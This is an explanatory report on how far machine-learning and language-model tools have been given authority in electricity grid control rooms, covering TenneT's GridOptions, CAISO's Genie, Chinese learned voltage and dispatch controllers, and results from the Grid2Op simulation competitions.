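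Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes similar results from an International Energy Agency survey, in which energy companies blamed a shortage of digital skills, fragmented data, cybersecurity concerns and weak policy support. The survey covered the whole energy industry, so it can't show what holds back control rooms in particular. Still, it fits ERCOT's account, in which much of the delay comes from ordinary problems with data and staffing.

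One of ERCOT's obstacles grows as operators give a model more authority. Data that nobody considered sensitive may need better security and a backup source once a model uses it for critical operational decisions. A forecasting tool can be unavailable for an hour without much harm, but a controller can't, so connecting the same model to equipment would make it considerably more expensive.

### GridOptions, a tool that proposes remedies

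TenneT built GridOptions to help operators decide what to do about an overload. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version for part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. This version considers changes at nine substations. Control room operators use it in the evening, when they check whether the next day's forecast flows are secure and can wait about an hour for an answer.

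The tool first calculates flows for every permitted layout at every time step, in normal conditions and after each single outage. For speed, it uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses and treats all voltages as equal to their nominal value. This makes the equations linear, so the tool can calculate the effect of an outage by multiplying by a fixed factor. In the first section's example, the factor was one half, because half of line B's power moved to line A. The tool is limited to layouts with at most three open busbar couplers, and it discards those in which a single outage would cut off part of the network.

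Far too many results remain, so a filter named after the game Tetris narrows them down. It first selects the layout that stays secure for longest. Then it finds the hour covered by the fewest selected layouts, adds the longest-lasting layout that covers that hour, and repeats until every hour has enough choices.

Next, the tool assembles layouts into strategies, each of which specifies the layout for every time step of the day. It judges them by five objectives:

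- the loading of lines in normal conditions
- the loading after a single outage
- how many times in the day somebody has to switch
- how many couplers are open
- how much switching each change of layout requires

These objectives conflict. Suppose the present layout has a loading of 98%, and changing to another would lower it to 85% but take two switching actions. If each action counts as much as 5 percentage points of loading, changing scores 85 + 10 = 95, which is better than 98. If each counts as much as 8 points, changing scores 85 + 16 = 101, and keeping the present layout is better. GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and, for each set, uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the sequences of layouts with the lowest total score. It also includes the simplest strategies, which keep one layout all day.

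The tool then groups strategies that use the same substations and picks a few from each group, such as the best on each objective. This typically leaves 20 to 30 strategies for a day. Because the DC approximation ignores voltage differences, the tool checks these strategies with a full AC calculation in the same commercial software TenneT uses in its operations.

The control room operator sees the strategies in a table, with the highest loading for each hour and the number of substations to change. The operator can also open the result for each outage, or a diagram of each substation in the style of the EMS. The operator, who may know something that wasn't available when the calculation ran, makes the final choice.

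#### What TenneT put into use

In the first deployment, control room operators received a fixed shortlist of strategies, which TenneT would revise perhaps once a month, rather than 20 to 30 new strategies every evening. The AC check and the display ran each day for the strategies on the list, while the search ran separately on data from past days. Viebahn and colleagues explain that the full search took too long and that a new set every day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can apply it.

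Faster computers can solve only the first problem. A machine's main advantage in topology control is finding remedies that people would miss, but those remedies take the longest to check. TenneT gave up some of that advantage by using a shortlist that operators had already evaluated, so that people could judge the proposals in an evening.

Fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, enough to bring a line at 110% of its limit back to that limit or below. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed all but one overload. These results are for forecast flows, however, and Viebahn and colleagues give no figures for how often control room operators adopted a strategy.

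None of this involves machine learning, which appears only in the list of possible improvements, as one way to speed up the calculation. In June 2026, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, by Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, described the tool in much the same way, as dynamic programming combined with engineers' rules of thumb. Two of its authors work at TenneT.

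Their proposal is another search method, and it weakens the case for using a learned controller a day ahead. Choosing among 100 layouts for each of 24 hours gives 100²⁴ possible plans. But control room operators want few changes, and a day with at most three changes can be divided into blocks in only 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 ways. For each block, the algorithm can look for the layout that performs best in the block's worst hour. Once the flows for each layout were available, the algorithm took less than three minutes to find every best trade-off for a highly congested day on the Dutch grid. It found plans with few changes and no overloads that were missed by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters a pool of candidate plans and keeps the best.

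That guarantee applies only within the model. The algorithm treats the forecast as certain and uses the DC approximation, so a plan with no overloads might still fail on voltage or stability. Groeneveld and colleagues see more promise in learned methods for urgent decisions than for day-ahead planning, where there is time to search on a network of this size.

### Language-model assistants

The clearest case of a language model in regular use is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. It uses the model to review requests to take equipment out of service, usually for maintenance. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Khuhro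 is an executive at OATI, which built the software with the grid operator and has a commercial interest in it.

The software, called Genie, divides the work among several programs. One examines the next day's requests overnight and reports anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third monitors critical outages as conditions change. For instance, if someone asked to take line B out of service on a windy day, software like this could find earlier outages of the line, flag a conflict in the engineer's notes and point to the relevant procedure. A reviewer would still decide whether to allow the work.

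Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how OATI developed the tool. OATI first met more than 200 of the grid operator's staff to learn how they worked. It adapted the models to historical outages, internal vocabulary and procedures, and wrote artificial test cases. In July 2025 staff were testing four programs one at a time, because language models can produce false information and errors are easier to trace in a single program. They hoped to have the tool in their outage software by December. By the time of Khuhro's 2026 account, the tool was in production and analysed the 500 next-day requests in less than eight minutes each night.

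The grid operator also chose speed as its first measure of success. According to Latitude Media, it was still working out how long a review took without the tool. Khuhro says analysts spend a total of about 40 hours per day on reviews, or a little over three minutes for each of 700 requests. Neither account gives the rate at which Genie misses requests that should have worried someone. That rate matters more than the eight minutes, because reviewers with three minutes per request will probably look hardest at the ones the software flagged.

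To address this worry, speakers on the industry panel that Khuhro describes recommended testing the model against older methods, validating each use separately, and keeping a person as a second line of defence. They also opposed letting a model retrain itself continuously on live grid data. They said staff feedback should lead to planned updates, so that engineers can test and reproduce what each version does. Remedial action schemes get similar treatment when their logic changes.

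#### Demonstrations and plans

Other assistants are at an earlier stage. EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, offers a public demonstration of an alarm assistant called aLLarMa. A user asks a question in plain English, such as which voltage alarms are active, and receives a diagram, a table and a written explanation. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (EPRI, 2026) describes a design that keeps operational data separate from the language model. EPRI believes this eliminates invented answers, but the slides include no test results to support that claim. In 2026 EPRI extended the assistant from providing information to suggesting basic actions.

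EPRI gives a second assistant, Raphson, more freedom. An engineer describes a planning study and approves a proposed scope of work. A group of AI agents then sets up the simulations, fixes simple modelling problems and writes the report. The agents can run for many rounds without help. If they make a mistake, no breaker moves, and an engineer can reject the study.

Choi and colleagues introduce eGridGPT, a research platform from the US laboratory now called NLR. It would combine a language model with several specialised programs and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Its intended uses include supporting decisions, estimating the state of the network where measurements are missing, and linking alarms to possible responses. Choi and colleagues consider testing, validation and human oversight crucial. PNNL has a related design, in which language-model agents call conventional simulation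 software to look for overloads and then repeat the N-1 check on any action they propose. PNNL's researchers acknowledge that language models sometimes refer to kinds of grid data that don't exist, and using the simulation for the physics helps with this weakness.

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations, support control room operators in real time and speed up studies of new connections. "Manage" could mean anything from a better display to closed-loop control, so the funding alone is weak evidence of how much authority the tools will have.

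### Where the tools fall on the authority levels

None of these tools sends commands to grid equipment. The forecasts have the widest influence because they feed into other decisions whether or not anyone looks at them. GridOptions proposes far more specific actions, but a strategy has no effect until a control room operator has read it, compared it with others and decided to carry it out.

| Tool | Status | Authority level | What people do |
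|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's load forecasts | In use | Informs, but dispatch uses the forecast unless someone changes it | Adjust the forecast and choose a dispatch solution |
| Elia's reserve sizing | In use | Informs, by setting a quantity of reserve | Approve the method in advance |
| ERCOT's battery and large-load forecasts | In use | Informs | Consult the forecasts when analysing a problem |
| ERCOT's price anomaly detector | In development | Informs | Investigate and correct the data |
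| GridOptions (search, no learning) | First version deployed at TenneT | Recommends | Choose a strategy, or none, and arrange the switching |
| Genie at the California grid operator | In production | Informs and recommends | Decide on each outage request |
| EPRI's aLLarMa | Public demonstration | Informs, with basic recommendations | Ask questions and judge the answers |
| eGridGPT and PNNL's agents | Research | Would inform and recommend | Would decide and act |
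| Genesis Mission grid tools | Funded in 2026 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

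## Where has a learned controller been allowed to act on a live network?

The clearest report of a learned controller acting on a live network comes from Xinchang County in eastern China. In June 2026 a reinforcement learning program there reportedly stopped hydropower units and reconfigured five distribution lines. The published account is only a few paragraphs long and does not specify whether a dispatcher approved the commands.

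A voltage controller installed in Jiangsu province in 2019 is far better documented, but its developers never state that its commands reached the generators. It may have run in shadow mode, in which software computes commands from live data but nobody carries them out. A third system, in Dali in the south-west, produces dispatch plans rather than commands.

| Case | Voltage level | Equipment | Authority level | Fallback | Source of the evidence |
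|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu, from 2019 | 220 kV and above | Voltage set points of 12 generators | Unconfirmed, probably shadow mode | None described | The developers |
| Jiangsu follow-up pilot | Not given | Capacitors and reactors in a small zone | Closed loop, under way in 2020 | None described | The same developers |
| Xinchang, 2026 | 35 kV and 10 kV lines | Hydropower units and five lines | Appears to act alone, approval unclear | None described | A state news service |
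| Dali, 2025 | Not given | None confirmed | Recommends, at most | None described | A trade news site |

The empty fallback column is surprising, because North American remedial action schemes have to pass component-failure tests. Any of these Chinese systems may have a similar safeguard, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

All four cases are Chinese. TenneT, PJM and ERCOT use tools that leave the action to people. It is unclear whether other grid operators in Europe, North America, Korea, India or Australia have tried closed-loop control, since a utility could easily have tested a learned controller on a few distribution lines without publishing anything about it.

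### The Jiangsu voltage controller

State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's electricity network, paid for the research behind the Jiangsu controller. Engineers at GEIRI North America, State Grid's research institute in California, began with a prototype called Grid Mind. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how they trained it on a simulated network of 14 nodes to choose voltage set points for five generators. Despite the paper's title, the design has control room operators verify each action before it takes effect.

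The successor went into the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019, where it exchanged data with the EMS every five minutes. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports its results for the city of Zhangjiagang, whose network has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants with 12 generators.

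#### What it observed and what it chose

The controller's 300 to 500 inputs are the voltage magnitude and angle at each node and the active and reactive power on each line. Active power is the part that does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth, which supports the voltage but uses some of the lines' capacity.

The learned controller outputs only five numbers, one voltage set point for each plant, which all the plant's generators share. Each generator's own voltage regulator would then hold the voltage at that value. The learned controller therefore takes over coordination between plants, while conventional equipment handles fast local control.

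The controller must keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 times its nominal value (213.4 to 235.4 kilovolts on a 220-kilovolt network) without overloading a line. Within those limits, it tries to reduce the power lost as heat in the lines by at least 0.5%.

The example range that Diao and colleagues give for the controller's set points, 0.9 to 1.1, is wider than the permitted band. If the Jiangsu version used that range, nothing in the controller itself prevented it from requesting a voltage outside the limits. Training had only discouraged such requests by lowering the reward for them.

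#### How soft actor-critic works

The training method, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of neural network. The *actor* is the policy, which turns a snapshot of the grid into set points. The *critics* estimate how much reward will follow from an action in a given state. Training repeats five steps.

1. The actor receives a snapshot and produces a spread of plausible set points for each plant, then draws one at random from each spread. At the very start, all the choices are random.
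2. A power flow program of the kind control centres already use calculates the voltages, flows and losses that would result, and from these the reward.
3. The software stores the snapshot, the action, the reward and the new state in a memory that holds between 100,000 and a million such records.
4. Two critics train on random samples from the memory until they predict rewards well. The method uses the lower of their two estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate actions it has rarely seen.
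5. The actor's weights change so that it more often chooses actions the critics rate highly.

The "soft" part is a bonus for keeping the choices varied. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E [ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. H measures how widely the actor spreads its choices in state sₜ, and α sets how much that spread is worth. Without the bonus, training might settle on the first tolerable set points it found and never try better ones.

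Each training episode is a single snapshot, which the controller has 10 to 40 attempts to correct. The episode ends early if all limits hold and losses have fallen far enough. Using single snapshots makes the problem easier than topology control, where early actions constrain later ones. Voltage set points are quick to change, so treating each five-minute period separately has little downside.

#### An odd feature of the reward

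When all voltages and flows are within limits and losses have fallen, the reward is

50 + 1,000 × (the fraction by which losses fell)

A controller that reduces losses by 3.64% therefore earns 50 + 36.4 = 86.4 points. It loses between one and two points if losses rise by less than 2%, and 100 points if they rise by 2% or more.

A breach of a limit has its own penalty, which grows with the size of the breach. A line 10 megavolt-amperes over its rating costs 10 points. The voltage penalty is much weaker. Suppose one substation is at 237.6 kilovolts, 2.2 above the top of its band. The published formula multiplies the distance from the upper limit by the distance from the lower one and divides by 100:

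(237.6 − 235.4) × (237.6 − 213.4) / 100 = 0.53 points

If the software measures voltage as a fraction of nominal, the penalty is practically zero. Either way, the controller would score better by leaving that voltage too high than by correcting it and increasing losses by 2%. An engineer would choose the correction, because losses cost money but excessive voltage damages equipment. The code may differ from the printed formula, and the results suggest that the two aims seldom conflicted. Still, a designer who has to express several priorities as a single number can easily make this kind of mistake, and it would be hard to notice from the controller's behaviour on ordinary days.

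#### Twice-weekly retraining

The developers ran three training processes in parallel with different settings. Some trained offline on stored snapshots, while one started from the best offline model and kept learning from new data. The developers then put the best-performing model into use, and they repeated this cycle twice a week.

The Jiangsu controller was retrained repeatedly to keep it effective as the grid changed and to stop it from fitting old data too closely. The results for a six-week period therefore cover up to a dozen successive models, none of which has a long record. In the four months that a North American review of a remedial action scheme can take, the controller would have changed more than 30 times.

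### How good are the Jiangsu results?

Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. They report that the controller produced valid controls in 99.41% of the snapshots and reduced losses by an average of 3.64%. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its allowed range. The controller fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

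The most obvious weakness is how they divided the data. They made two extra copies of each snapshot, shuffled everything, and then assigned 80% to training and 20% to testing. The chance that both other copies of a test snapshot also landed in the test set is only about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of the test cases probably appeared in the training data too. Even without the copies, shuffling would have been a poor choice, because the grid at 14:05 looks much as it did at 14:00. Training on December and testing on January would have been fairer.

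It is less clear how far this undermines the 99.41% success rate. That figure refers to "real-time application" over the whole period, so it isn't just the test-set score. If the controller produced its set points as each snapshot first arrived, it couldn't have trained on that snapshot, and the copying wouldn't matter. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because 99.41% implies only about 43 failures, and the controller struggled through roughly its first 150 snapshots in training. Either it had already trained on older data before the six weeks began, or the developers calculated the figure afterwards.

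At most five of the failures involved a voltage problem that the controller couldn't fully fix. Most of the other 38 or so probably arose when every voltage was already within its band. In those cases, the controller may have only failed to reduce losses, or it may have created a new problem. The difference would matter a great deal to a control room, but Diao and colleagues don't define a valid control precisely enough to tell which happened.

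The data also contains only 7,249 snapshots, 60% of the about 12,100 that six weeks at five-minute intervals should yield. The developers trained only on snapshots for which the power flow calculation reached a solution. If the others are missing because the calculation failed, they might include some of the most difficult moments. The whole period was in winter, so the controller never had to handle a summer peak.

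#### Would a simple rule have done as well?

For a given amount of power, a higher voltage means a lower current, and losses fall with the square of the current. Raising every voltage by 1.9% would therefore cut losses by about

1 − 1/1.019² = 3.7%

which is almost exactly the controller's average. The permitted band is 10% wide, so there may often have been room to do this. An engineer's rule to run all five plants near the top of the band might have captured much of the benefit. Diao and colleagues compare losses only with their level before the controller's action. They don't compare the controller with a fixed rule or a conventional optimiser.

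A replication of the Grid Mind experiment gives this objection more weight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, Thayer and Overbye (2020) rebuilt the experiment as closely as they could and tested the trained controller on 5,000 new cases. With every line in service, it succeeded in all of them, but it used only two of its 3,125 possible combinations of set points. It had learned to turn the voltage down, which worked every time because the cases were so alike. Three generators in the standard test network start with their voltages set too high, and demand never rose far enough to pull any voltage too low.

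When Thayer and Overbye removed one line at random in each case, the success rate fell to 83.8%. If the first action failed, the controller sometimes repeated it until time ran out or cycled through the same few actions. Grid Mind used an older learning method on a tiny network, so this rate does not indicate how the Jiangsu controller would perform. The two combinations are a more useful result because they show that a perfect score can come from an easy test. After experiments on networks of up to 500 nodes, Thayer and Overbye concluded that such methods did not yet consistently outperform conventional ones.

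The limits in the Jiangsu controller's reward apply to the current state of the network, and Diao and colleagues describe no check for N-1 security. Set points that minimise losses now could leave a substation's voltage outside its band if a line then trips.

#### Did the set points reach the generators?

Diao and colleagues' software probably received live data and calculated set points, while the reported results came from a simulation. They write that the controller adjusts the 12 generators' set points every five minutes, which suggests a closed loop. But they describe their evidence as numerical studies on real snapshots "in the real-time environment", and their conclusion refers to simulations. They also mention a separate pilot, still under way, to apply learned voltage control in closed-loop form, which they would have little reason to announce if the main controller already operated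 that way.

As the developers moved towards real commands, they gave the pilot simpler equipment and a smaller area than the main controller. It would switch capacitors and reactors, which raise or lower the voltage in fixed steps, in one small zone. A capacitor switched at the wrong moment shifts the local voltage by a known amount, while a bad set point at a large power plant affects much of a city.

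Accounts of the pilot's results are hard to find, which could mean that it failed or that nobody wrote up its success. Diao and colleagues report similar performance after extending the main controller to larger parts of the province. They also list difficulties, including poor data and models, too few useful samples, connecting to the control centre's software without interrupting it, and coordinating the controller with the people on shift.

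Speed was not a reason to leave people out of the decision, because the trained controller acts only once every five minutes. It answers in less than 20 milliseconds, which leaves nearly the whole interval for a full simulation of the proposed set points, and probably enough time for a person to approve them.

### The Xinchang pilot

On 12 June 2026, Xinchang had too much solar power. As temperatures and solar output rose, an "AI-powered dispatch agent" issued commands to halt hydropower units and automatically changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines. This eliminated a reverse flow. The only account that is easy to find, in English or Chinese, is *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), published by Xinhua Silk Road, a business service of China's state news agency.

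A reverse flow occurs when a local network produces more power than it consumes and the surplus runs back through the substation to the higher-voltage grid. It can push voltages above their limits and interfere with protective relays set for one-way flow. Suppose customers in an area use 20 megawatts at midday, while solar panels produce 18 and small hydropower stations produce 6. The surplus of 4 megawatts flows out. If the hydropower stops, the area imports 2 megawatts instead.

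Changing a line's operating mode most likely means changing where it connects. Grid operators usually run distribution lines as branches, each fed from one substation, with open switches where two branches meet. Closing one switch and opening another moves a group of customers, or a solar farm, from one substation to a neighbouring one. If demand there is high enough, it can absorb the surplus power.

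These actions suit an early trial of closed-loop control because hydropower units can stop and restart within minutes, and a mistake on a 10-kilovolt line usually affects one town or a few villages. Opening the wrong switch could still cut power to those places, and closing the wrong one could energise a line that a crew is working on.

#### Who approved the commands?

"Instantly responded" and "automatically" suggest that nobody confirmed the commands. If so, the controller either acts alone within limits or acts unless someone vetoes the action within a very short window. But a journalist might use the same words if a dispatcher had pressed a button to confirm. The commands to the hydropower units could also have been instructions that station staff carried out.

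Xinhua Silk Road doesn't report any limits on what the program may do, any procedure for taking it out of service, what happens if a switch fails to move, or how often the program has acted. It describes a single success, which a company chose for publication, and that can't show how the program performed on other days.

The article reports that solar forecasts in the area reached an accuracy of 97.2% after the pilot began, but that figure measures the forecasts, not the decisions. It also reports that the local "renewable energy consumption rate" rose by about 32% from the year before. If that is a relative increase in the share of available renewable power that the area uses, the earlier share can't have been above 76%, because 76 × 1.32 is already 100. At least 24% of the available power was then going unused, and new batteries, new customers or different weather could account for part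 of the improvement. The article also leaves out whether the hydropower stations could store the water they didn't use. If they had to spill it, the program exchanged one kind of renewable power for another.

State Grid Zhejiang, the provincial company that runs the pilot, planned to expand the system within the province, but it is unclear whether it has. In December 2026 the company announced that it was leading or taking part in six projects on a national list of AI trials in energy. *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* (徐 and 张, 2026) describes one of them as a dispatch system for very large cities that would cover perception, understanding, decision and control. It doesn't mention Xinchang. "Control" could mean that the company intends to use closed-loop control on a much larger network, but the announcement describes only plans and gives no results.

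### What the same company does elsewhere

Another State Grid Zhejiang tool, Guangqing, helps show how unusual Xinchang would be. It assists dispatchers in Hangzhou, the provincial capital, during heatwaves. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) describes a day in August when a 220-kilovolt substation was at risk of overloading. Mo Yajun, the head of the shift team, typed in the problem, and Guangqing produced a map of the loading and a plan for moving demand to other substations. Mo said that dispatchers issue their orders based on such plans, which saves at least half an hour compared with working out a plan by hand.

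Guangqing has the authority only to recommend actions, and people make the decisions. It covers 505 substations and more than 9,500 lines, a far larger network than the one in Xinchang. The company says it has made dispatch more than three times as efficient and raised supply capacity by 18.2%, but neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was measured.

Dispatchers in Jiaxing, another city in the province, also make the decisions themselves. China Daily (2025) reports that a dispatcher there used an assistant called Qihang to deal with a tripped line a few hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. Qihang detects anomalies, makes phone calls in a synthetic voice and drafts the paperwork for switching. In a trial in the county-level city of Pinghu, the company found that Qihang cut the time dispatchers spent looking for information by 30%. The company has since begun introducing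 it in other counties.

Closed-loop control without any reported learning has gone further. On 6 September 2026, a fault occurred on a 10-kilovolt line in Shaoxing, the city that administers Xinchang. Control-centre software tried to isolate the fault by opening a switch remotely, but the switch jammed. 朱 and 钱 (2026), in *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级*, explain that the older software would have stopped there and waited for people to arrive. The new version instead used the next switch outward, which cut off a slightly larger section. It can then restore supply to the healthy sections through backup connections, trying them in order of priority if the first one fails.

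The company calls this an "intelligent" closed loop, but 朱 and 钱 describe a fixed sequence of steps and no learned component. The term "AI dispatcher" in Chinese news reports may therefore cover a good deal of ordinary automation. Their article is mainly about the fallback, whereas Xinhua Silk Road mentions no fallback for Xinchang.

The Shaoxing case makes the Xinchang report more believable and a little less dramatic, because it shows that State Grid Zhejiang already lets software operate 10-kilovolt switches without waiting for a person. If the Xinchang controller does act alone, it has a kind of authority that the company had already given to software that follows fixed rules. It would be new in using a trained policy to choose which switches to operate, and in doing so to manage surplus solar power, where a few minutes' delay would normally do little harm.

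Other Chinese sources suggest that Xinchang is an exception, or that a dispatcher was involved after all. *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), published in the business newspaper 经济参考报 a month after the event, reports that people in the industry expect humans to keep making the decisions, with AI assisting, for a considerable time. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on virtual power plants (groups of small generators, batteries and customers run as one plant), gives a reason in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?*. Gao says current law can't assign responsibility for an AI tool's errors, so a grid that puts reliability first mostly uses such tools to assist with decisions.

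### The Dali demonstration

In December 2025, Huairou National Laboratory in Beijing and China Southern Power Grid, which runs the network in five southern provinces, released a large model for power systems. They had tested it at the power supply bureau in Dali, Yunnan province. Seetao's *The world's first native power professional large-scale model has been released!* (2025) explains that "native" means the developers designed the model for electricity networks rather than adapting a general-purpose one. The model combines measurements with the physical laws of the grid and written operating procedures.

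The model can infer the state of the grid in about 35 milliseconds, and it cuts the time needed to prepare dispatch plans from hours to minutes. Neither task involves issuing commands. Seetao writes that the model supports "autonomous operation" of the grid but never describes it as connected to a switch or a generator, so the evidence shows at most that it makes recommendations.

The reported benefits are hard to interpret. Seetao reports that the average consumption rate of renewable energy rose by about 25% and that the grid used an additional 120 million kilowatt-hours of green electricity a year, or 14 megawatts on average. If both figures refer to the same plants, those plants had been delivering about 480 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 55 megawatts on average, which one or two large wind farms could produce. The demonstration may therefore have covered only a small group of plants.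 Seetao also reports that after little training the model stays equally accurate across billions of operating conditions it has never encountered, but it describes no test that supports this.

The developers plan to move from city networks to provincial and then regional ones. A larger network would make the planning task harder but would not give the model more authority. The model would gain authority only if a grid operator connected its plans to equipment, and nobody has reported that happening in Dali.

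### A design that leaves out the control room

Some Chinese grid companies are studying far more autonomous arrangements. In *Scalable Power Dispatch Automation Methods Based on Artificial Intelligence*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose giving every solar plant, battery and group of flexible customers its own learned controller. Most of the team, including the lead author, work in the automation section of Guangxi Power Grid Company, in the region next to Yunnan.

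In this design, a central program calculates a price for each point on the network every five minutes, with higher prices where power is scarce or lines are congested. Each local controller uses the price and measurements from its own equipment to make a new decision every 15 seconds. A battery that is less than half full might still discharge if the local price is high enough, and a nearly full one might keep charging when the price is low. Nobody in the control room sees or approves the individual decisions. People could influence them only through the central program, and an error in its prices would reach every controller at once.

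Yin and colleagues work for a grid operator, but their controller has not yet controlled a real battery. They tested it on a simulated distribution network with 33 nodes, a standard test case. They report that the controller needs only 7.5 milliseconds to decide, even with 500 units, and that the grid can accept all the available solar power.

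## How well do learned controllers run simulated grids, and how can they be kept within limits?

Nearly all the evidence on how well learned controllers perform comes from simulators. On a small simulated grid, the best now keep the power on about 98% of the time. On a simulated grid of 118 substations, the winner of a 2022 competition kept it on 82% of the time. Neither test required controllers to keep the network N-1 secure, meaning able to withstand the loss of any single component. Engineers can put a fixed safety check between a learned controller and the equipment, but the check relies on a model of the grid, so any mistakes in the model carry over to the check.

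### How the competitions work

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. RTE wanted machine learning researchers as well as power engineers to work on the problem (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*). Contestants submit a controller, and the organisers test whether it can run a simulated grid alone. The grid grew from 20 lines and five generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020 (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*).

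The simulator, Grid2Op, is free software from RTE. A typical run covers a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. Each step works as follows.

1. The controller receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the output of every generator.
2. It picks an action, or none. It can first try out actions in a more limited simulation that relies on forecasts.
3. Grid2Op carries out the action if the rules allow it.
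4. A power flow program calculates the new flows from the actual demand, wind and sunshine, which the controller couldn't know in advance.
5. Grid2Op disconnects any line whose overload has lasted too long, typically 15 minutes. The line's power then moves to other lines and may overload them too.

The controller can redispatch generators or take topology actions. In 2020 it had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. To protect equipment, the rules typically allow changes at only one substation per step and require a 15-minute wait before the controller acts on the same equipment again. In some competitions, a program called the opponent disconnects lines at random. In 2021 it disconnected lines about once a day, for two to eight hours each time.

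In Grid2Op, a run ends as soon as any customer loses supply, which counts as a blackout. Real operation is less strict, because a grid operator can cut off one district to save the rest of the network.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how controllers were scored in the 2020 competition. Each controller ran the grid for 24 separate weeks. A week scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that does nothing, and 80 for reaching the end. Up to 20 more points were available for lower operating costs, but no controller earned any. A controller that completed 18 weeks and only matched the do-nothing controller in the other six would average 18 × 80 / 24 = 60.

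### What the winners achieved

The best controller of 2020, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, scored 59 in a contest with an opponent and 51 in a second contest where the share of renewable power was unknown in advance. RTE's expert system, which follows engineers' rules and simulates possible remedies, set a baseline of about 25.

Learning explains only part of that lead. The runner-up in the second contest scored 49 without learning, by simulating a list of 200 useful switching actions. The top ten controllers in both contests all simulated their candidate actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues conclude that the teams didn't fully trust a learned policy by itself.

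The 2022 winner, from the Austrian company enliteAI, makes it possible to measure what the simulation adds. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, adapted AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Their controller steps in only when a line exceeds 98% of its limit. During training, it then builds a tree of possible futures. It tries a switching action in the simulator, tries another from the resulting state, and so on. At each branch it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

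Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where Q is the average result of that action so far in state *s*, and P is a neural network's estimate of how promising the action is. N(s) counts the visits to the state and N(s,a) the times the search has tried the action there. The second term shrinks each time the search repeats an action, so less familiar ones get a turn, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. Training then adjusts the network to favour the actions that kept the grid running longest.

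Dorfer and colleagues tested several versions on 52 weeks held out of training, with ten random variations of each week. The trained network alone, using its top suggestion every time, kept the grid running for 50.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for a program that simulated every action on a list of 2,000. When the controller simulated the network's top 25 suggestions and used the best one, the figure rose to 65.3%, so the network was useful mainly for narrowing the search.

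Redispatch alone did better than any of these, at 74.5%. Combining it with the learned controller raised the figure to 82.1% and cut average redispatch and curtailment (limiting wind and solar output) from 988 megawatts to 396. But 82.1% is still far from what a grid operator needs, because losing 17.9% of the total time means that at least 17.9% of the weeks ended early, which is nine or more blackouts a year.

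### Newer results on a smaller grid

Two recent studies reused the 14-substation grid from 2019, with runs of 8,064 steps, or 28 days. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 20 lines its own small controller and trained a manager to decide which one should act. This system kept the grid running for 6,114 steps on average, compared with 647 when no action was taken. It took 0.19 seconds per decision, while an expert system that relied on simulation took 2.56.

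*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reported that an AlphaZero-style controller survived for 7,937 steps, or 98.43% of the maximum. The starting version, with enliteAI's original reward, survived for 92.83%. The improvement came from a simpler reward of one point for each step the grid stayed up and zero for a blackout. A refined version of PPO, the training method behind the 2023 winners, reached 91.80% with far less training.

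Zetto and colleagues also tried a search with no guidance from a neural network. It ran for 7,220 steps, about as many as a guided version (7,250), and needed less training. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may come more from the search and engineers' rules than from the learned policy. This agrees with the 2020 results and with TenneT's choice of search over learning for GridOptions.

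| Controller | Simulated grid | Time survived | Doing nothing | N-1 security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorfer and colleagues, 2022 | 118 substations | 82.1% of a week | 19.2% | Not enforced, but random line outages |
| Fabrizio and colleagues, 2025 | 14 substations | 75.8% of 28 days | 8.0% | Left to future work |
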